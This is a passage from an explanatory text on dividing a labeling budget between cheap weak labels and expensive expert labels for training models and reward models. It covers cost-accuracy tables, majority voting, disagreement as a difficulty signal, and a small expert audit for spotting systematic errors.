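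### One budget, spent in different ways

Mallen and Belrose also measured how best to divide a budget between accurate and weak labels. They priced an accurate label at $1 and a weak one, from a 0.5-billion-parameter model, at 10 cents. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the weak labels, then on the accurate ones. The table shows the best average accuracy on three classification tasks at each budget.

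| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

The model learned most from many poor labels when the budget was small, from a mixture of poor and accurate labels when it was moderate, and from accurate labels alone when it was large. At 257 dollars, the best mixture spent roughly half the money on each kind. Larger models needed fewer accurate labels, which favors using experts, although these tasks mostly drew on knowledge the models already had. The tasks also had definite answers, so the budgets at which the best plan changes may be quite different for preferences.

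Suppose a developer has $36,000 to spend on preference labels, which cost $1 each from cheap evaluators and $10 each from experts. The cheap evaluators are as accurate as the raters in the earlier voting example, who were right 95% of the time on the easy two-thirds of pairs and 35% of the time on the hard third. The experts are right 95% of the time on both.

| Plan | Pairs labeled | Easy pairs right | Hard pairs right |
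|---|---|---|---|
| One cheap label per pair | 36,000 | 95% | 35% |
| One expert label per pair | 3,600 | 95% | 95% |
| Cheap labels for easy pairs, expert labels for hard ones | 9,000 | 95% | 95% |
| Two cheap labels per pair, and an expert if they differ | about 8,700 | 99% | 55% |

The cheap plan produces by far the most labels, but those labels train the reward model to prefer the wrong answer on hard pairs. The plan that divides the pairs by difficulty looks best, but it beats the expert plan by less than one would expect from the number of pairs. If the best achievable gain grows with √(log M), as Aouad and colleagues propose, labeling 9,000 pairs instead of 3,600 raises that gain by only about 5%. A developer who isn't sure which pairs are hard may do better to pay experts to label all of them.

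The last plan, which uses disagreement as a sign of difficulty, works poorly. Even if the two cheap evaluators make independent errors, they agree on 54.5% of hard pairs, and they are wrong on about three-quarters of the pairs they agree on. A shared misconception would make them agree even more often.

Cheap labels are a better purchase than expert labels if their errors are random. Suppose the cheap evaluators are right 75% of the time on every pair, which is also their average in the example, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of nine would be right 95% of the time, for 9 dollars instead of the expert's 10. If the expert charged 50 dollars, the nine cheap labels would be a much better purchase. Cheap labels can also be the better choice if the model is already competent in the hard subject and the evaluators' mistakes are difficult for it to copy, as in the more successful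 weak-to-strong experiments.

The developer can find out which situation applies by spending a small part of the budget on an audit. Two hundred expert labels on randomly chosen pairs would cost 2,000 dollars and include about 67 hard pairs. The cheap evaluators would be right on about 35% of those, with a standard error of six percentage points, which is clearly worse than guessing. Their overall accuracy of 75% would not show this, so someone would have to notice that the mistakes were mostly about prepayments.
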